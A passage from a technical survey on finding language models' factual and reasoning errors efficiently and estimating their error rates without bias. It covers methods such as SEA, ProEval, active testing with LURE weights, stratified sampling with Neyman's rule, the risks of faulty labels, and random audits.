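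A learner usually can't identify easy examples, so Hacohen and colleagues used typical ones. Their method, TypiClust, groups the pool into as many clusters as there are labels to collect and picks the example in the densest part of each. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a classifier trained on ten labelled photographs chosen this way, along with unlabelled ones, reached 93.2% accuracy, which they report as a 39.4% improvement over random selection.

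Whether a budget counts as small depends on the task. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) describes a test for which kind of strategy suits the current budget before committing to one. The test led to the same decisions when the researchers used different strategies of each kind.

Only part of this advice applies to a search for errors. The target model probably does best on typical questions, since strong models more often fail to recall facts from pages that few people visit. ALPS favors unusual wording, which suits an error search better, but it would miss popular misconceptions because people express them in ordinary words.

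Clustering is the most useful part. Suppose a searcher sorts a pool into 100 clusters and labels the most typical question from each. If the 1% of questions that the model gets wrong form their own cluster, the searcher is certain to find it, whereas 100 random labels would have a 37% chance of missing it. With only 40 clusters, such a small group would probably end up inside a larger cluster, where the most typical question would be one the model gets right.

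### Following errors through Wikipedia

*Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduces *stochastic error ascent* (SEA), a method that starts at random and then searches outward from the errors it finds. SEA searches English Wikipedia, divided into 28.8 million paragraphs. For each paragraph tested, GPT-4o writes multiple-choice questions and rewords them, giving 25 questions in total. The answers come from the paragraph, so nobody has to label anything by hand.

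The search goes as follows:

1. Draw 40 paragraphs from across Wikipedia's 13 main categories and put the questions to the target model.
2. If the target gets more than half the questions on a paragraph wrong, mark it as a *source error* and remove it from the pool, so that the search can't return to it.
3. For each source error, find the 50 most similar paragraphs. SEA compares *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. To save time, it first finds similar articles from their summaries and then compares the paragraphs inside them.
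4. Pick 40 of these paragraphs at random and test the target on them.
5. Drop the source errors that have led to few other errors, and go back to step 2.

For step 5, SEA records which source errors led to which paragraphs. It then computes a *cumulative error* for each source error $p$:

$$\pi(p) = \frac{1}{|D(p)|}\sum_{v \in D(p)} T_v$$

Here $D(p)$ is the set of paragraphs linked to $p$ later in the search, directly or through others, and $T_v$ is the target's error rate on paragraph $v$. SEA drops $p$ if the result is below 0.5. This helps because a failure may come from weakness across a whole subject or from a single awkward fact, and only the first kind leads the search to more errors.

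Song and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B. They compared SEA with AutoBencher, an earlier system that takes a topic, retrieves related pages over several rounds and builds a difficult benchmark from them. On equal numbers of questions, the models' average error rate was 0.38 with SEA and 0.30 with AutoBencher. DeepSeek-V3 had the widest gap, with error rates of 0.42 and 0.26 respectively.

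They also report that SEA found 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery, in which a language model invents test tasks from its own knowledge. That ratio is hard to interpret because they counted failing paragraphs for SEA and failed tasks for Automated Capability Discovery.

A comparison with random selection is a better test of whether errors cluster. For four of the models, Song and colleagues replaced the retrieved paragraphs with random ones. The error rate over the whole search barely rose, whereas with the full method it climbed steeply and then levelled off. When they kept the retrieval but left out the pruning in step 5, the error rate matched the full method's for a few steps and then fell below it. So errors do tend to have other errors near them, at least among facts from Wikipedia.

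The search is also cheap. Twenty steps used 20,000 questions on 800 paragraphs. Writing the questions cost about $30 per target model, and getting the answers cost between $0.35 and $48, with reasoning models the most expensive.

*Identifying the Achilles’ Heel* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triplets, such as "Oasis, first played at, the Boardwalk". Its system, HalluHunter, uses fixed rules to turn triplets into questions. It starts with random triplets and then favours those on which models often make mistakes. The nine models tested got up to 55% of the questions wrong.

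### How the first batch shapes the search

The topics of the failures SEA finds depend on its first batch. When that batch covered all 13 categories, many of the failures concerned culture and the arts, history, health and science. Song and colleagues repeated the search on six models, drawing the first 40 paragraphs from all of Wikipedia without regard to category. This time the failures mostly concerned sport, with others about music, transport projects and Russian place names.

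They interpret the sports failures as a systematic weakness of the models. Another possible explanation is that many Wikipedia paragraphs are about sport, so a random starting batch contains plenty of them and the search then stays close to them. Running the search from several different starting batches would give a better picture of where a model is weak.

A surrogate model that could predict failures anywhere in the pool would depend less on the starting point. Song and colleagues trained two sizes of BERT on 4,402 paragraphs from a longer search to predict from the text alone whether GPT-4o would fail. The two models were right on 66% and 68% of the test paragraphs. This accuracy is weak, but the task was hard because nearly all the paragraphs already resembled a known failure.

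### Borrowing results from other models

*ProEval*, a system from Huang, Zeng and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), addresses the cold start by using results from previously tested models. Models tend to fail on the same questions, which makes committees less useful but means that earlier results can help begin the search.

ProEval's surrogate model is a *Gaussian process*. For every question, it provides an estimate of the target's score, where 1 is a failure and 0 a success, and a variance that measures how uncertain the estimate is. It also gives each pair of questions a *covariance*, which is high if failing one makes failing the other more likely. After the target has answered $t$ questions, the estimate for question $x$ becomes

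$$\mu_t(x) = \mu(x) + k(x, X_t)\,K_t^{-1}\,\big(y_t - \mu(X_t)\big)$$

where $\mu$ is the estimate before testing, $k$ is the covariance, $X_t$ is the set of questions asked so far and $y_t$ is their scores. $K_t$ holds the covariances among those questions, plus an allowance for noise. The variance shrinks at the same time:

$$k_t(x, x) = k(x, x) - k(x, X_t)\,K_t^{-1}\,k(X_t, x)$$

Suppose two questions each start with an estimated failure probability of 0.2 and a variance of 0.16, their covariance is 0.12, and the noise variance is 0.04. If the target fails the first question, the estimate for the second rises to $0.2 + \frac{0.12}{0.20} \times 0.8 = 0.68$, and its variance falls to 0.088.

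ProEval's *prior* is the set of estimates and covariances it starts with. If other models have already answered the same questions, ProEval can use their average scores as the estimates and compute the covariances from how the scores vary together. Otherwise it can compare embeddings of the questions and give similar questions a high covariance. It can use these embeddings as they are (*raw*) or adjust them to fit other models' past results (*tuned*). The searches for failures used embeddings.

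Using other models' scores directly would hide errors that only the target makes. If every earlier model got a question right, the scores on that question have zero variance and zero covariance with the scores on any other question. No result on another question could then change the prediction that the target will also get it right.

ProEval chooses the next question from the pool with this acquisition score:

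$$\alpha(x) = \mathbf{1}\big[\mu_t(x) + \beta\,\sigma_t(x) \geq \lambda\big] \times k_t(x, x)$$

The first factor is 1 if the question is a plausible failure and 0 if it isn't. Here $\lambda$ is the score that counts as a failure, $\sigma_t$ is the square root of the variance, and $\beta$ sets how strict the test is. With $\beta$ at zero, a question counts as a plausible failure if its probability of failure is at least 50%. Among the plausible failures, ProEval trades some yield for exploration by picking the question with the most uncertain estimate, even if another is more likely to fail.

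Huang and colleagues used this rule to search for errors by Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 100 questions per run. The questions came from GSM8K and StrategyQA. StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, require combining several facts.

| Choice of questions | StrategyQA: wrong answers | StrategyQA: questions until first failure | GSM8K: wrong answers | GSM8K: questions until first failure |
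|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.3% | 9.3 | 7.0% | 11.7 |
| ProEval, raw embeddings | 48.0% | 3.0 | 30.0% | 4.0 |
| ProEval, tuned embeddings | 46.0% | 4.0 | 28.0% | 4.0 |

These are large gains, and the first failure came much sooner, as it should with a solution to the cold-start problem. Recall was probably more modest. If the pools were the full sets of 1,603 and 1,319 questions listed in the study, the error rates from random sampling imply about 277 errors in StrategyQA and 92 in GSM8K. The best search would then have found about a sixth of the StrategyQA errors and a third of the GSM8K errors.

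### Writing new questions

A fixed pool may contain few questions of the kind the target gets wrong, so ProEval can also have a language model write more. It gives this generator the pool questions with the highest acquisition scores as examples and tells it to imitate their reasoning.

A further version also assigns a topic to each new question. It treats the choice of topic as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, like deciding which of several slot machines to play when their payouts are unknown. ProEval uses a well-known rule called UCB1, which in its standard form picks the topic $s$ with the highest value of

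$$\bar{r}_s + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_s}}$$

where $\bar{r}_s$ is the share of questions on the topic that the target has failed, $n_s$ is the number asked on it and $t$ is the number asked in all. Suppose that after 100 questions, the target has failed 10 of 25 on one topic and 1 of 4 on another. The scores are 1.01 and 1.77, so the rule picks the less tested topic despite its lower failure rate. In a run of only 100 questions, the rule will mostly spread its choices across topics.

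Huang and colleagues tested these versions on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the stronger Gemini 3 Pro as the generator. The table gives the share of generated questions that the target got wrong:

| Guidance for the generator | StrategyQA style | GSM8K style |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 7.3% |
| Random topics | 20.0% | 5.3% |
| Random examples | 22.3% | 6.3% |
| ProEval's examples, raw embeddings | 40.3% | 27.7% |
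| ProEval's examples, tuned embeddings | 33.0% | 20.7% |
| ProEval's examples and topics, raw embeddings | 26.0% | 31.3% |
| ProEval's examples and topics, tuned embeddings | 33.0% | 20.7% |

Guidance roughly tripled or quadrupled the yield on the maths problems but gave almost no advantage on the StrategyQA-style questions, where one version of ProEval did worse than no guidance.

The unguided rate of 30.3% looks like an anomaly, though. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B, both weaker targets, failed only 20.5% and 15.2% of unguided questions from the same generator, Gemini 3 Pro. With five other generators, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 6.5–15.1% of unguided questions and 24–43% of guided ones. Gemini 3 Pro's unguided questions were also unusually similar to each other, so many of the failures may have been variations on a few themes.

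Guidance also helped find failures in GPT-5, which had the lowest failure rates of the five target models. With ProEval's examples, topics and tuned embeddings, GPT-5 failed 18.9% of the StrategyQA-style questions and 16.8% of the maths problems, compared with 5.1% and 3.2% without guidance.

These figures give only weak support for choosing topics with a bandit. With raw embeddings, adding topics lowered the yield on StrategyQA-style questions and raised it slightly on maths. With tuned embeddings, it made no difference. The questions covered a wide range of topics even without choosing topics this way.

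### When other models are a poor guide

Huang and colleagues tested ProEval on entirely new questions, which have no earlier results, only for estimating the target's error rate, so it isn't clear how well it would find individual errors. They labelled 1% of the questions in each of nine benchmarks, treating each benchmark in turn as new. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, estimates based on raw embeddings were more accurate than those from random sampling on six benchmarks and less accurate on the other three. On StrategyQA they were off by 13.4 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for random sampling. When ProEval could use other models' scores on the same questions, it was off by 1.1 points.

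Using results from unsuitable models can be worse than using none. On GSM8K, some pairs of source models gave estimates with 100 times the error of the best pair. Gemma-3-12B behaves unlike most of the other models, and a prior based on their scores gave an estimate of its GSM8K error rate that was off by 29.8 points, compared with 6.3 points for random sampling.

To guard against this, ProEval groups models by their answers on other benchmarks and uses only those in the target's group. If the group has fewer than three source models, it gives no estimate. This happened in 17 of 78 tests, and the remaining estimates were off by 2.7 points on average. Using every available model and always giving an estimate led to an average error of 2.8 points, so the safeguard made little difference by that measure. The median error was 1.1 points with the safeguard and 1.3 without it.

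Estimates based on other models' scores seem to be more reliable for stronger targets. For Gemini 3 Pro, they were more accurate than random sampling on all nine benchmarks. However, when a model makes few mistakes, a method can estimate their number well without identifying the questions it got wrong. A model far ahead of all earlier ones will probably make many of its errors on questions that they all got wrong too, but their scores may not help predict its results on those questions.

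### A search that never checks the answers

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, tried to find the boundary without any labels. A 9-billion-parameter model writes the questions, and one of three smaller models answers them. Their system uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn a reward. The reward for a question is the change in the entropy of the target's response since the previous one:

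$$r_t = |E_{t-1} - E_t|$$

A question is inside the boundary if its entropy is 40 or less and outside if it is 170 or more. Only about 20% of more than 2,000 responses fell between these thresholds.

This locates something closer to the model's decision boundary than its knowledge boundary. One question placed outside the boundary is whether there are limits to human creativity. Many answers to that are reasonable, so high entropy doesn't indicate ignorance. A question placed inside is which treaty ended "the Russo-Persian War", though there were several such wars. The system doesn't check which treaty the model named, so it would count a wrong answer as knowledge if the model gave it consistently.

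Answer length probably also affects the entropy. The entropy of a single token chosen from a vocabulary of tens of thousands can't exceed about 12 nats, so values near 200 must be totals over many tokens. These totals tend to be higher for longer answers.

### Are the generated questions valid?

Premise 3, that the labels are right, is harder to satisfy when a language model writes both the questions and the answers. Song and colleagues had five students check the answers to 1,000 randomly chosen SEA questions against their source Wikipedia paragraphs, and all 1,000 passed. This is good evidence that the answers match Wikipedia, but it doesn't establish that the questions are clear to a model that can't see the paragraphs.

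Another result from Song and colleagues gives some reason for doubt. They took 1,000 questions that GPT-4o had got wrong and asked them again with the relevant text in the prompt. GPT-4o got only 28.6% right, little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They conclude that the model relied on its memory even when the text contradicted it. That would be surprising in such a simple reading task, and unclear questions or mistakes in the set-up could also explain the result.

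For ProEval, Huang and colleagues solved 80 of the generated questions themselves and found that Gemini 3 Pro's answers, which were used as labels, were right for 72 (90%). On the other eight, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong answer five times, a different wrong answer twice and the right answer once. The faulty labels therefore hid five real errors and caused one right answer to be counted as an error. Huang and colleagues infer that the true failure rate is higher than the one they report. This is true of the 80 questions, but eight faulty labels are too few to show that it is true in general.

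The published examples are less reassuring. Of the five maths problems listed as the target's failures, two have no consistent answer. In one, a contestant answers 15 questions and gets three times as many right as wrong, which would mean 3.75 wrong answers. In the other, a character is 25½ years old according to one clue and 13⅓ according to another. A third problem has a consistent answer but requires sharing 85 jelly beans equally between two bowls.

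A search for errors tends to collect faulty questions, because it favours questions where the target's answer differs from the recorded one, and a question with no valid answer will often produce a difference whatever the target knows. Telling the generator to write harder questions probably makes this worse. If 5% of the generated questions are invalid and the target "fails" all of them, and it also genuinely fails 5% of the valid ones, about half of the recorded failures will be false. A searcher should therefore check the labels on the recorded failures, because a random sample of all the questions could greatly understate how many of those failures are false.

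This risk is lower for questions from existing benchmarks, because people have usually checked the answers. ProEval's yields of 48.0% and 30.0% from fixed pools are therefore stronger evidence than its results with generated questions. Wang and colleagues built HalluHunter's questions from stored facts using fixed rules, which also avoids a generator's arithmetic mistakes, although any errors in the database would remain.

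### Many errors or many kinds of error

A search can have a high yield and still find only one weakness. In the invented pool, 80 of the 780 stable answers are wrong. Suppose 40 of those errors are in one subject with 80 questions, and the other 40 are scattered among the remaining 700. A random first batch of 40 questions will contain about two errors from that subject. If the searcher then labels the rest of the subject, they will have found about 42 errors with 116 labels, while the same number of random labels would find about 12.

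That would be a clear improvement on repeated sampling. But 40 of the 42 errors reflect the same weakness, and the scattered errors have no failing neighbours to lead the search to them. We also don't yet know how much real stable errors cluster. SEA's failures persisted across several questions and rewordings, which suggests many were stable, but neither Song and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues sampled answers repeatedly to check.

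The number of wrong answers can also exaggerate how much a search has found. SEA uses 25 questions for each paragraph, and some are rewordings of others, so one missing fact can produce several errors. Counting failing paragraphs or distinct missing facts would measure this more fairly.

When ProEval searched the fixed StrategyQA pool using raw embeddings, it did not concentrate on one subject. Its questions were spread across topics about as evenly as random ones (71.9% of the maximum possible entropy, compared with 68.4%). But they were more alike in meaning, scoring 0.71 on a measure of variety where random questions scored 1.00. Huang and colleagues gained a much higher yield in exchange for this moderate loss of variety.

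A searcher can limit the risk by capping the number of labels used near any one error and reserving some for random questions throughout the search. In the invented pool, labeling 100 random answers from the 664 stable ones still unchecked would find only about six more errors. But those labels could reveal weaknesses that the first batch missed, and they would help estimate the overall error rate without bias.

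## Sampling bias: what an actively chosen sample can and cannot show

A good search for errors produces a sample with a higher error rate than the full pool. In the invented pool of 1,000 questions, someone who labels only the 220 unstable answers will find that 54.5% of them are wrong. If they take this as the model's overall error rate, they will overstate the true rate of 20% by a factor of almost three. Premise 4, that the chosen questions represent the rest, therefore fails whenever a search works well, unless the searcher corrects for how they chose the questions.

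Simple arithmetic can correct for sampling bias if every question had some chance of being selected, but no calculation can show what the method missed among questions it could never have selected.

### A group the learner never queries

The first section described an example from *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008), in which a learner never queries one of four groups of data and ends with an error rate of 5% when 2.5% is possible. The learner's final rule fits almost every label it has collected, so its near-zero error rate on those labels doesn't reveal the missed group. An uncertainty-based search for a language model's errors can fail in the same way. It never labels the questions to which the model consistently gives the same wrong answer, so its records contain no sign that such questions exist.

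Dasgupta and Hsu's remedy is to sort the unlabelled data into a tree of clusters, from one that contains everything down to single points. The learner labels random points from the current clusters, splits any cluster that turns out to have mixed labels, and gradually samples less from clusters that look pure. Because the points are chosen at random within each cluster, their labels give a fair estimate of what the cluster contains. Dasgupta and Hsu prove that if $m$ nearly pure clusters cover the data, the number of labels needed is roughly proportional to $m$.

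The method can still waste labels. Suppose two clusters are the same size, but 5% of the points in the first are in the minority category, compared with 50% in the second. The learner will take about ten times as many labels from the second cluster. Those labels achieve little if that cluster can't be divided into purer groups, while the first cluster might have been easy to improve. A cluster of ambiguous questions could use up the labeling budget in this way.

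### Correcting the estimate with weights

When every question has some chance of selection, the searcher can correct the error rate by giving more weight to the questions that were less likely to be chosen. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, worked out how to do this when each question can be chosen only once. Their formula is called LURE, for levelled unbiased risk estimator. If the pool has $N$ questions and the searcher labels $M$ of them, the estimated error rate is

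$$\hat{R}_{\text{LURE}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m z_m, \qquad w_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\cdot\frac{1-r_m}{r_m}$$

Here $z_m$ is 1 if the $m$th labelled answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and $w_m$ is its weight. The ratio $r_m$ is the question's chance of selection at that step divided by its chance under random selection.

Suppose the budget is 100 labels from the pool of 1,000. If the first question selected was twice as likely to be chosen as it would be under random selection, its weight is 0.55. If it was half as likely, its weight is 1.90. Under random selection, every weight is 1. The weights also approach 1 as the budget approaches the size of the pool, because there is less bias to correct.

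Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth proved that LURE is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated samples, as long as every question has some chance of being selected. If some questions have no chance, the estimate leaves out their errors. In the invented pool, a search that can choose only unstable answers misses 80 stable errors, so LURE's average estimate would be 12%, which is too low. The unweighted estimate is 54.5%, which is far too high.

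Most of the methods in the earlier sections have this problem because they always take the question with the highest score. An easy fix is to have the searcher, with a small probability at each step, choose a question at random instead. Low-ranked questions will then have a small but known chance of selection.

When the labels are for training a model, removing the bias may not help. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth found that their weights improved linear regression but made a neural network for recognising handwritten digits slightly worse. The network fits its training examples too closely, which makes its errors look rarer than they are, while active selection makes them look more common, so the two biases partly cancel. This doesn't happen when measuring a finished model, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend the weights for that purpose.

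### Measuring a model with fewer labels

Weighting removes the bias, and a good choice of questions can also make the estimate more precise than one from a random sample of the same size. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) uses a surrogate model to predict how badly the target will do on each question, draws questions with probabilities proportional to those predictions, and corrects the result with LURE. In tests on image classifiers, this method needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on the simpler datasets and about half as many on a harder one.

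A sample chosen to train a model well is often poor for testing it. BALD, the committee score that avoids questions on which every member is equally undecided, did worse than simple entropy in these tests. Answers to such questions may be impossible to improve, but they still count towards the error rate.

Kossen and colleagues also found that the target model's own predictions are a poor way to find its errors. Choosing questions by one network's entropy gave worse estimates than random sampling. On a larger image dataset, another network's entropy was very low for some confident mistakes, so the method would rarely choose them. Several separately trained networks caught most of these mistakes. In one comparison, the best surrogate was a random forest, a simpler kind of model, probably because it made different mistakes from the target.

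Drawing questions in proportion to their actual loss would give the exact error rate from a single label, but the tester would already have to know which answers were wrong. Using predicted probabilities of error instead gives much smaller gains. Suppose the surrogate correctly predicts a 54.5% chance of error for each unstable answer in the invented pool and 10.3% for each stable one. Drawing 100 questions in proportion to these chances gives an estimate with a standard error (its typical distance from the truth) of about 4.0 percentage points, the same as random sampling.

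This happens because only about 40 of the labels go to stable answers, and those labels reveal about four errors. Each of these errors counts almost twice, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the sample contains two or six of them. A better rule uses the square root of the predicted chance of error, which follows from a formula in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026). This rule assigns about 61 labels to stable answers and reduces the standard error to 3.6 points.

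### Active testing on language models

Retraining a surrogate after every label is impractical with large language models. Berrada and colleagues gave their surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt and then left it unchanged. They tested the method on four text-classification tasks, with up to 400 labels. Across tasks, models and budgets, the estimation error was a median of 32% lower than with random sampling.

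The surrogate could be much smaller than the target. Llama-2-7B worked well for testing Llama-2-70B, and Gemma-3-4B, from another developer, worked too. The tester didn't have to run the target on the whole pool, because the surrogate's uncertainty was often a good enough guide. On the harder questions of MMLU, the method still beat random sampling in most settings, but not when the target was Llama-2-70B with examples in its prompt.

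Berrada and colleagues estimated the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the target gives to the correct label. A confident mistake raises this average much more than a hesitant one, so the 32% doesn't apply directly to error rates.

They also repeatedly resampled the weighted losses to estimate how accurate a single run had been. Overall, their 95% intervals contained the true value 88% of the time. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues object that this treats the losses as independent, although each choice affects the next. Their own intervals account for the dependence and become valid as the number of labels grows.

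Another approach uses the surrogate's predictions in place of the missing labels, much as ProEval's estimates rely on other models' results. It can work well with very few labels, but any error in the surrogate carries over directly to the estimate. With Berrada and colleagues' fixed surrogates, this approach was usually less accurate than LURE.

### When the weights make things worse

LURE is right on average, but a single estimate can be far off. If a question is one-twentieth as likely to be chosen as it would be under random sampling, and the method happens to choose it first, its weight is about 18. With a budget of 100 labels, an error on that question adds about 18 percentage points to the estimated error rate.

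This seems to be the problem when language models write out their answers in full. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted LURE to such answers on four benchmarks, choosing questions by either the surrogate's average token entropy or its semantic entropy. Neither version beat random sampling with 100 labels.

The first version does poorly because token entropy also reflects differences in wording. Semantic entropy removes that problem but LURE still failed, so Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to LURE's weights. The surrogate and the target often have high entropy on different questions. When the surrogate has low entropy on a question that the target gets wrong, the method rarely selects that question and gives it a very large weight when it does. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues found that random sampling beat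 LURE on two image datasets, and they also suspect that the surrogate predicted the losses badly.

Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Active Testing*, had more success with LURE on multiple-choice questions. They turned each question into a statement based on the model's second-choice answer, and asked the model whether the statement was true or false. Choosing by the model's own entropy gave nearly twice the estimation error of random sampling, averaged over three datasets. The best score reduced the error by about 40%:

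$$A(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log P(\text{True} \mid x) + \log P(\text{False} \mid x)\big]$$

This score gives more weight to questions on which the model is overconfident, although they describe it as giving less. It equals 0.69 when the model is evenly split and 2.31 when it is 99% sure. The score probably works because it never falls below 0.69, so no question has a tiny chance of selection and no weight becomes enormous. Entropy, by contrast, is close to zero for the questions the model is surest about.

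Ashouritaklimi and colleagues offer a different fix, which uses a cheap model's answers as stand-ins for the correct ones. The tester calculates what the target's loss $\ell$ on each question would be if the cheap model's answer were correct, written $\tilde{\ell}$, and averages this over the whole pool to get $\tilde{R}$. LURE then runs on the adjusted loss

$$\ell - \lambda(\tilde{\ell} - \tilde{R})$$

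instead of on $\ell$. The part in brackets averages zero over the pool, so for any fixed $\lambda$ the estimate stays unbiased. If the cheap model is a good guide, the adjusted losses vary less than the originals, and large weights do less damage. This method beat LURE and, with one exception, random sampling on tables of numbers and on images. They did not test it on language models.

### Dividing the pool into strata

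A simpler way to avoid extreme weights is to divide the pool into groups, called strata, and choose at random within each. If stratum $h$ contains $N_h$ of the $N$ questions, and a share $\hat{p}_h$ of the answers labelled in it are wrong, the estimated error rate is

$$\hat{R}_{\text{strat}} = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat{p}_h$$

In the invented pool, the strata are the 220 unstable answers and the 780 stable ones. Their error rates are 54.5% and 10.3%, so the formula gives 12% + 8% = 20%, which is the pool's true error rate. The estimate is unbiased even if the strata predict errors poorly, for example because the model's confidence is badly calibrated, but it is less precise.

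The tester also has to decide how to divide the labels among the strata. The rule that gives the most precise estimate dates from a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa et al., 2026) writes it as giving each stratum labels in proportion to $N_h S_h$, where $N_h$ is the number of answers in the stratum and $S_h$ is the standard deviation within it. For right and wrong answers, $S_h$ is $\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$, which is largest when half the answers are wrong. $N_h S_h$ is about $220 \times 0.498 = 110$ for the unstable answers and $780 \times 0.303 = 237$ for the stable ones, so a budget of 100 labels splits into about 32 unstable answers and 68 stable ones.

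A searcher who wanted to collect errors would use all 100 labels on unstable answers. The table compares several ways to allocate the labels. The standard errors omit a small correction for pool size.

| Choice of 100 labels | Unstable | Stable | Errors found | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random from the whole pool | about 22 | about 78 | 20 | 4.0 points |
| In proportion to stratum size | 22 | 78 | 20 | 3.6 points |
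| Neyman's rule | 32 | 68 | 24 | 3.5 points |
| Equal numbers | 50 | 50 | 32 | 3.7 points |
| Unstable answers only | 100 | 0 | 55 | No valid estimate |

The best sample for estimating the error rate is quite different from the best one for finding errors. Here the equal split is a good compromise, since it finds a third more errors than Neyman's rule and its estimate is only slightly less precise.

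Splitting the labels equally among strata can be a bad choice when the strata differ greatly in size. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, grouped GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by the confidence the model stated. Most of the answers were in a few large groups. With 200 labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 points with equal numbers from each group, 2.46 points with numbers proportional to group size, and 2.41 points with Neyman's rule. The usual formula gives about 2.8 points for a plain random sample, so the proportional split and Neyman's rule helped a little, while the equal split was worse than not stratifying.

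Liu and colleagues replaced LURE with stratification. A small surrogate model answers each question ten times. Questions whose ten answers all mean the same thing (zero semantic entropy) form one stratum, and the rest are split into four strata of equal size. With 70 labels, this method lowered the squared error by up to 28% compared with random sampling. It needed 15–28% fewer labels for the same precision. For GPT-5.4 on GPQA Diamond, with the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano as the surrogate, 22 labels gave the same precision as 30 randomly sampled ones.

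Neyman's rule requires the error rate in each stratum, which the tester doesn't know at the start. Liu and colleagues estimate each stratum's standard deviation from how often the surrogate's answers agree with each other, then add 0.75. The standard deviation of right and wrong answers can't exceed 0.5, so no stratum can get more than 1.67 times as many labels per question as another. The stratum where the surrogate's answers always agree therefore still gets a good share of the labels.

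In one set of tests, their version of Neyman's rule, which uses estimated standard deviations, had 83.7% of the squared error of random sampling. Allocating labels by stratum size gave 91.4%, and Neyman's rule with the true standard deviations gave 82.8%. The difference between those last two figures shows how much Neyman's rule could improve on allocation by stratum size, but small differences in these results are unreliable. With a budget of 100, the estimated version appeared to do five points better than the one using the true standard deviations, probably because of chance and rounding.

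*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that estimating the error rates from a small first batch can make Neyman's rule less efficient than an equal split. In the invented pool, there is about a one-in-three chance that ten random stable answers will all be right. If they are, a tester who took that result at face value would estimate a standard deviation of zero for the stable stratum, give it no more labels, and report an error rate of about 12%. This repeats the problem of Dasgupta and Hsu's missed group, which the method was designed to avoid.

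*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) reports that, on a set of images, Neyman's rule gave too few labels to the stratum where the model seemed almost certain to be right, although the model's results there varied considerably. Setting a minimum number of labels for each stratum gives some protection against this. Morikawa and colleagues' method instead treats each stratum's standard deviation as uncertain. Before every label, it draws a plausible value for each standard deviation and picks the stratum where another label would help most if those values were correct.

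### Wrong labels in active samples

Active testing also depends on premise 3, that the labels are right. Berrada and colleagues' method failed when they used Llama-2-70B as both the surrogate and the target on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They checked the 45 sentences with the highest losses, where the target gave the recorded label a probability below 0.7%, and found that 75% of the labels were wrong. With a looser cut-off that included 136 sentences, 67% were wrong.

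Removing the 45 sentences reduced the problem, and removing all 136 solved it. The 7-billion-parameter surrogate had worked well even without this cleaning. A likely reason for the difference is that the larger surrogate made the same predictions as the target on the mislabelled sentences, so its estimated loss on them was almost zero. The method would then rarely choose them, but any it did choose would have both a huge loss and a large weight.

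Mislabelled questions are probably common among the apparent errors of any strong model. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected 114 models' answers to nearly 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. They flagged the questions on which weaker models matched the recorded answer more often than stronger ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. By their count, 81% of the flagged questions had a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the others. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% of the labels were wrong.

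GPT-5.4 decided which labels were wrong by combining the judgements of several strong models. If those models shared a mistake, a correct label would have counted as a wrong one, so the true percentages may be lower. Anyone who uses Land and Bikel's method to clean up search results faces the same problem. When every strong model gets a question "wrong", the label may be bad or the models may share an error that a committee can't detect, so a person has to check.

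Using a second language model as the judge makes labels cheaper but less reliable. If the judge accepts a share $s$ of the right answers and a share $\alpha$ of the wrong ones, and accepts a share $a$ overall, the target's accuracy is

$$\theta = \frac{a - \alpha}{s - \alpha}$$

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If the target is right 80% of the time, the judge accepts 84% of its answers, and the formula recovers the 80%. But the tester needs human labels to estimate $s$ and $\alpha$, and if the two are close, small errors in either estimate have a large effect on the result.

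Choi and colleagues calculated whether this saves human labels compared with checking a random sample directly. Even under favourable assumptions, it saved labels for only 6 of 56 pairs of target and judge on MMLU-Pro, and for none on a benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have taken about four times as many human labels as checking directly. Most judges accepted nearly all the right answers, but several also accepted many wrong ones. Such a judge is even less useful for finding errors, because it accepts many of the wrong answers the search is meant to find.

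### Random audits

A search can end because the budget has run out or because it has stopped finding errors, but neither shows how many errors remain. Suppose a searcher labels 200 of the unstable answers in the invented pool and finds 109 errors. Choi and colleagues give a formula for bounding the whole pool's error rate without assuming anything about the unchecked answers. In this example, the rate is between 10.9%, if the other 800 answers are all right, and 90.9%, if they are all wrong.

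Labelling a random sample of the unchecked answers narrows this range quickly. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ random answers are all right is $(1-p)^n$. With $n = 300$ and $p = 1\%$, that chance is about 5%. So if an audit of 300 random answers finds no errors, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For an audit of $n$ answers that finds no errors, this limit is about $3/n$. If the audit of 300 finds one error, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

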